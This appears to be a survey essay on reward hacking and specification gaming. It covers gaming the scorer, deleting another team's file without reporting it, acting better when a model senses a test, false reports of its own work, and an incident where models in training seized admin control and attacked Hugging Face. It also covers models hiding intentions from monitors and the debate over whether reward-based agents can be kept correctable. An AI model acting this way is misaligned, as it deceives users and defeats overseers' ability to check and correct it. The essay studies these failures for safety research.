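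These results are compatible if greater ability helps a model find both honest solutions and exploits. Suppose a model cheats only when it can't find an honest solution and can find an exploit. A weak model that solves 50% of the tasks and finds an exploit for a fifth of the rest cheats on 10% of them. A strong model that solves 90% and finds an exploit for four-fifths of the rest cheats on 8%. If the strong model solves only 40% of a harder set and still finds an exploit for four-fifths of the rest, it cheats on 48%. Thaman's results partly support this explanation, since models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. It can't be the whole explanation, because models on the benchmark sometimes took a shortcut when an honest solution was available.

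### The newest models

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar story of 6 December, describes a report finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report is almost certainly Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which other outlets had covered in nearly the same words three days earlier. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others come from the tracker.

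| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

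Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they suggest that developers can reduce at least some kinds of cheating. But a model's rate on one set of tests may be a poor predictor of its rate on another. Valentine's chess test used GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that now has the lowest rate in the table. In Hoang's replication, GPT-6 Astra took the shortcut in every game. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in the table, but on a different benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

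Those last figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), who doubts that Fable's low rate can be taken at face value. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 also recognises tests without being told, its rate elsewhere may be low partly because it behaves better when it thinks it is being observed. A more innocent explanation is that the line clarified the task by showing that more than the score mattered, as Hoang's definition did. Under either explanation, the rate would depend on cues that may be missing in ordinary work.

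Some of Fable's reports were also false. In runs that the automatic grader flagged, the numbers in Fable's code differed from those in its descriptions of its solutions, and the difference affected what the solutions did. At first the flags seemed to be mistakes because the descriptions sounded legitimate. On a separate programming task with a known scoring flaw, Fable exploited the flaw. peralice calls all these findings tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

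Anthropic's audits raise the same concern about Mythos 5.2, released alongside Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, examiners with access to the model's internals found signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a measured cheating rate for the effect of evaluation awareness.

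### What models learn from exploitable tests

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when cheating earns reward. They trained a model on artificial documents describing ways to exploit tests, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those exploits worked. Once the model began to use the exploits successfully, its behaviour got worse on all six of the team's measures of misalignment (acting against what its developers want). According to Rogero's summary, this behaviour included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research, none of which the programming tests rewarded. Further training on human judgements removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

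Shaping rewards for the wrong behaviour made earlier agents drive in circles or touch a ball repeatedly, but did not make them worse at unrelated things. One possible explanation for the difference is that a language model has learned from text in which cheating often appears alongside other misconduct, so reinforcing cheating may make the other misconduct more likely. The model in the experiment was taught the exploits beforehand, so the result is better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat than of how readily ordinary training teaches it to cheat.

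EleutherAI had trouble producing the behaviour from a different starting point. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the team expected. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily after training on examples of cheating. The spread of bad behaviour therefore seems to depend on the model, though InternetUA reports that Anthropic found it again in research from August 2026.

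A large incident at OpenAI suggests how far exploitation can go during real training. Rogero recounts that for over two months in 2026, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get the answers to a test. Training had been rewarding the successful exploits, but without a comparison run it is hard to say how much this contributed to the attack.

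Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Seeing a cheat was enough to produce these differences, so developers who remove exploits from training could still see cheating spread when agents work together.

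### Inoculation prompting and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to close the exploits. Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, for example by removing files that contained answers, and exploit rates fell by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of correct work. This resembles the repairs designers made to StarCraft and hide-and-seek. Closing exploits thoroughly is harder when agents can use the internet and write their own tools. When Qwen's developers blocked some routes to published solutions, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

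Developers can instead use a second model as a monitor to spot cheating, and subtract reward when it does. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see. In an OpenAI experiment from March 2025, models trained this way learned to write chains of thought that hid their intentions, and kept cheating. Because the monitor had become part of the reward, it was another proxy the models could exploit. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and fixing those instead of penalising the model.

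Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from the exploits that remain in its training. During training, developers add a line to the instructions saying that exploiting the tests is acceptable for this task. The model may still cheat and earn reward, but training then reinforces cheating with permission rather than cheating against the user's wishes. Developers leave the line out when they deploy the model. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the wider misbehaviour better than training on human judgements did.

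Developers normally try to correct a faulty reward to match the instruction, whereas inoculation prompting changes the instruction to match the reward. It also lets developers see which tests are exploitable, because the model does not need to hide exploits it is allowed to use.

The method leaves the exploits in place, so training can still make a model better at finding them, and a model that learns to pass tests by cheating may not learn to do the task. Researchers also don't understand well why the method works. Rogero reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one defence among several. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that common interventions against this kind of misalignment can hide it instead of removing it. The model then behaves well in most situations but badly when something in the context triggers the old behaviour, so a test without the trigger would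 miss the problem.

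## 2017–2026: whether success in games shows how to specify open-ended tasks

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go with a reward based only on whether it won, drew or lost. David Silver, who led the research, thinks the same kind of learning can also work in medicine, teaching and science. His critics reply that it worked in games because the rules already defined what counted as winning.

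### The case for reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that people can describe any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). *Reward is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, also argues that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. In its example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

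Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turn these ideas into a research programme. Taken together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reward function can express any goal.
2. An agent that maximises reward in a rich enough environment will learn whatever skills that takes.
3. The world offers plenty of measurable quantities to build rewards from, such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels.
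4. Where the resulting reward is wrong, users' reactions can correct it.

If all four hold, agents could learn open-ended tasks by trial and error, as AlphaZero learned chess. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents never progressed from closed problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards" to open-ended ones. They expect newer agents to do so because those agents can act in the real world through computers.

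Games give good evidence that reward can produce skills nobody taught. The hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps and boxes without being rewarded for it. But games provide little evidence about how to find a reward for an open-ended goal, because the rules of Go and chess already define what to reward.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. They separate the question of what Alice's task is from the question of whether any reward function would get Bob to do it. They consider only Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier.

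One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all others.

To see why, suppose the agent may start in any square and all four policies are best from every start. Then each of the four moves is a best move in every square, so a policy that zigzags earns just as much. The designer can fix this by including the agent's last move in the state and giving a reward of 1 for repeating it.

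Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a finite environment or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and looks for rewards under which the acceptable policies earn more. They ran it on random tasks in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, so inexpressible tasks are not confined to specially constructed examples. They were more common when the acceptable policies differed a lot from each other.

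There is also a proof that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer therefore needs to know where the agent will act. The designer of a Go program knows this exactly, but the designer of a household robot does not.

Even when a suitable reward exists, the algorithm can find it only if Alice first describes the task completely, for example by listing every acceptable policy. She can do that for a small grid, but for a task such as helping someone learn Spanish, writing that description is most of the difficulty.

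### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
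- **Transitivity:** anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

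The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice in economics, and they guarantee that a number $u$ can represent how good each history is. A designer could then reward every step by the change in $u$, and the rewards would telescope to the value of the whole history, as shaping rewards do. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory, because it gives

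$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step and $h$ is the rest of the history. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

The grid task fails the fifth condition, which allows a first step to shrink the difference between two histories but not to reverse it. After a step left, the designer prefers another step left to a step up, but after a step up, the designer has the opposite preference.

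Limits on average behaviour can violate independence. Suppose a racing team wants to win as often as possible while averaging at most one collision per race. Policy C wins 20% of races and never collides. The table combines it with the other two policies.

| Policy | Races won | Collisions per race | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | Yes |
| B | 90% | 2 | No |
| A in half the races, C in the rest | 35% | 0.5 | Yes |
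| B in half the races, C in the rest | 55% | 1 | Yes |

The team prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a mixture of B and C to a mixture of A and C, because both mixtures are within the limit and the first wins more. No fixed penalty per collision can produce both preferences. If a win is worth 1, the penalty would have to be above 0.4 to rank A ahead of B, and below 0.4 to rank the mixture of B and C ahead of the mixture of A and C.

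Completeness may also be too strong an assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis excludes goals involving values that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Having no preference between two things differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would switch for any small improvement.

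Winning at Go easily meets all five conditions. For other goals, the theorem gives designers conditions to check, but it doesn't help them work out what they want.

### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a board game may have a single clear objective, but argue that most real tasks have several that conflict. *Reward is Enough* had anticipated this objection and said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can't produce every sensible compromise.

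Suppose a home robot has three possible policies. One scores 10 for cleaning and 0 for keeping quiet, another scores 0 for cleaning and 10 for keeping quiet, and a balanced one scores 4 on each. If the robot maximizes a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, one of the first two policies always scores at least 5, while the balanced one scores 4. No choice of weights makes the robot choose the balanced policy, even if its owner would.

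This objection applies to weighted sums, and a designer can avoid it while still using a single number. If the reward given at the end of the day is the lower of the two scores, the balanced policy gets 4 and the others get 0. A strict priority, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, is harder to express as a single number. It violates continuity, and with any finite weight on safety, a big enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough increase in risk.

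Using several rewards makes more tasks expressible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies, including the set of four straight-line policies on the grid, can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards.

Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. If an agent has learned about each objective, its owners can change the trade-off without retraining it from scratch, and can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. An agent that is unsure about a trade-off can stop and ask. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The factory's control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, so it tries to shut down safely.

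These advantages are real, but they apply only to objectives that someone thought to include. The StarCraft agents that left the battle and let the built-in AI win it would have scored well on any list of objectives that didn't cover whether the agents did the fighting themselves.

### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton mainly object that people judge current language models' answers before seeing the consequences. An expert might rate a cake recipe without anyone baking the cake. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens, such as whether the person who ate the cake liked it. AlphaGo Zero supports this argument, since a network trained to win overtook one trained to predict experts' moves.

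In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest that a neural network choose and combine the measurements used to reward an agent for open-ended requests. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then guide changes to the network. This resembles the training of DeepMind's Quake III agents, in which the rewards for game events evolved to produce more wins. But the designers of those agents wanted them to win, whereas a user's reported satisfaction is another proxy for fitness.

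Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind could become very powerful but argues that the proposal would not make them do what users want. A fitness agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user to express it.

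Suppose the adjustable network sets the weights on 100 measurements. Byrnes argues that choosing the weights cleverly doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous when optimized hard enough. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". He adds that an agent may learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agents did.

Silver and Sutton rely on correcting the reward over time. They consider a hypothetical machine that turns the whole world into paperclips because its reward counts paperclips, and argue that with their method, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. People already revise targets when they see others gaming them. Silver and Sutton admit that, as with human targets, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

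Byrnes calls this method "the usual agent debugging loop": train the agent, see what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change something and try again. He expects it to keep working for systems like OpenAI's o3, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding its intentions. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people will notice a bad reward in time to change it.

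The results from games support Silver and Sutton's position when people can see the fault and the agent can't interfere with the repair. OpenAI fixed visible faults in hide-and-seek, and in Atari, continued human comparisons stopped exploits that frozen reward models allowed. But feedback can also reward a fault that people can't see, as it did with the claw that only seemed to grasp an object. No game-playing agent in these cases tried to prevent its designers from correcting it, so the cases don't show whether a more capable one would. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, models exploited an internal system for over two months before anyone found out. This makes late detection a realistic possibility, although it doesn't show that the models planned to avoid correction.

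In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver declined to claim "that we have the answers" and said safety would need an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025 and later presented the paper's ideas in a talk, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver has since started a company to build a superintelligence that learns endlessly from experience. Byrnes had asked for a more specific answer, in the form of reward function code that others could try to break. His reason, given in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), is that he expects reward hacking to return as a serious problem because designers write reward functions in code, which lacks the shared understanding that natural language relies on.

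### A written reward as evidence

A different response is to accept that designers will make mistakes and build agents that allow for them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She never imagined the robot would encounter lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight through when it reaches some.

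Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights the designer wrote for features such as grass and dirt, $w^*$ is the set she would have written if she had thought of everything, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along a path $\xi$ that the robot would take in $\tilde M$ under the written reward. A larger $\beta$ means more trust in the designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

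The training environment had no lava, so every weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain uncertain about its value. Which route the robot takes depends on how it plans under that uncertainty. Suppose each square of dirt has a reward of −1, the short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the long route crosses eight squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −20, 0 or 20.

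| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −23 | −3 | 17 | −3 | −23 |
| Long | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

In "Inverse Reward Design" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), a robot is uncertain which reward function its designer intended. If it maximises the average reward across the possible functions, it still drives through lava, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect it. It avoids the lava when it maximises the worst-case reward instead.

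In simulated maps where the robot could identify each terrain, a robot using this method reliably avoided the lava. The method worked about as well when the robot received only 50 raw measurements per square and had no lava detector, if the designer defined the reward directly on those measurements. It did worse when a classifier labelled every square as grass, dirt or target and the designer defined the reward on those labels. That task was harder because the method had to find weights on the raw measurements that matched the intended behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

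The same caution would make the robot avoid the unfamiliar square even if it contained a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer when the reward is unclear. Armstrong and colleagues later did something similar in CoinRun, with one question about the coin.

"Inverse Reward Design" presents its method as a remedy for reward hacking and mentions the boat race, where winning and scoring points may go together until the boat finds a loophole. OpenAI's boat found one by circling in a lagoon to collect points, but that lagoon was part of the game it trained on. A robot using this method would assume that the designers had chosen a reward that worked well in that game, and would treat circling as evidence of what they wanted. The method can help with surprises that appear after training, but not when designers fail to work out what their reward favours during training.

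Language models start with far more information about what people want than this robot has, and their training text describes lava as dangerous. But an agent also has to act on what it infers. o3 planned to exploit a timing test even though, when METR asked, it answered that the plan went against the user's intention.

### Move 37 and the flipped block

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares AlphaGo's Move 37 with a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The robot's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot wasn't touching it. Stacking the block would have raised that face, but the robot turned the block upside down instead, which also raised the face and was easier.

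Both solutions surprised people, but they earned the reward, so someone testing a learning algorithm would count them as successes. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from wanted to unwanted, and say there is no objective way to tell the wanted ones from the unwanted ones.

The rules of Go show whether a strange move helped to win, so nobody had to understand Move 37 to know that AlphaGo had won the game. In the Lego task, the reward doesn't show that anything is wrong, so somebody has to look at the table and know what "stacked" means. A better learning algorithm would find more moves like Move 37 in Go, but with the Lego reward it would only get better at flipping blocks. This is why Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve.

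The designers could also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. That would rule out this exploit, but even this simple task needs several conditions, and it is easy to forget one. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming. The mistakes in these cases vary widely, but the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are.

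Designers of tasks outside games also make assumptions without noticing. A system that directs traffic might exploit a security flaw in the road network's software. It might also nudge drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach, and so satisfy their preferences by changing them. A Go program can't do the same, because its moves can't change what counts as winning.

### Proofs and understanding

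Mathematics looks like the best candidate for extending the success of game-playing agents beyond games, because a program called a proof checker can test every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. The result is as clear as that of a game of Go and doesn't depend on the mathematician's opinion of the argument.

DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in much the same way as the company's game-playing programs. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (2026) that by September 2026 AI had also solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

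Much less is known about how developers rewarded the newer systems during training. They may have used a proof checker, known final answers, another model's judgement of written arguments, or a mixture. Correct proofs don't show which, because a proof can be checked however the system learned to write it. The results therefore show that AI can do this work, but not that it learned to do so from a reward as exact as the one in Go.

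A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to decide whether that statement captures the original problem. A wrong definition could let a system prove an easier statement, much as a faulty test let the NetHack agent pass the task of finding the Oracle by having its character hallucinate.

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners made a more basic objection in a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026). Famous problems used to be useful landmarks because anyone who solved one had usually found a new method. The medallists think AI companies are harming mathematics by racing to solve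 them as a benchmark.

The number of solved problems is an exact measure of progress in mathematics, but Goodhart's law still applies to it. When people had to gain insight to write a proof, more proofs meant more understanding. If a system can produce proofs in some other way, the number of solved problems may rise without anyone understanding more.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. An AI's proof may also take many people to interpret, as some human proofs do.

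Go offers some support for Nguyen. AlphaGo's reward did not include teaching people, but professionals learned from it because they chose to study its games after it had won, and they changed how they play. Whether mathematicians will do the same depends on two things a proof checker does not measure: how readable the proofs are, and whether anyone has the time and incentive to study them.

### Judging research proposals

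No automatic test can settle how valuable a research proposal is, the way a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, much of which concerns the risks of future systems or whether a model is being deceptive.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with estimated human agreement of 77%.

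The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, or about 55 pairs, compared with 46 expected from guessing. The uncertainty is roughly ten percentage points either way, and nearly all the models scored close enough to chance that they might have been guessing. Some of these models were among the best at general agent tasks, where success is easier to check.

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers, and Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little computation and apparently couldn't search the web.

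A higher score would still show only that a model agrees with researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the researchers' preferences are a proxy for good research. They are also what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, and a model trained to match them could learn to reject a good idea that the researchers had underrated. Silver and Sutton's alternative would be to run the research and reward the results. That could work for a proposal to make a model pass a particular test, but for a proposal about the risks of systems that don't exist yet, the results might arrive years later, and people would still have to agree on how much the research had helped.
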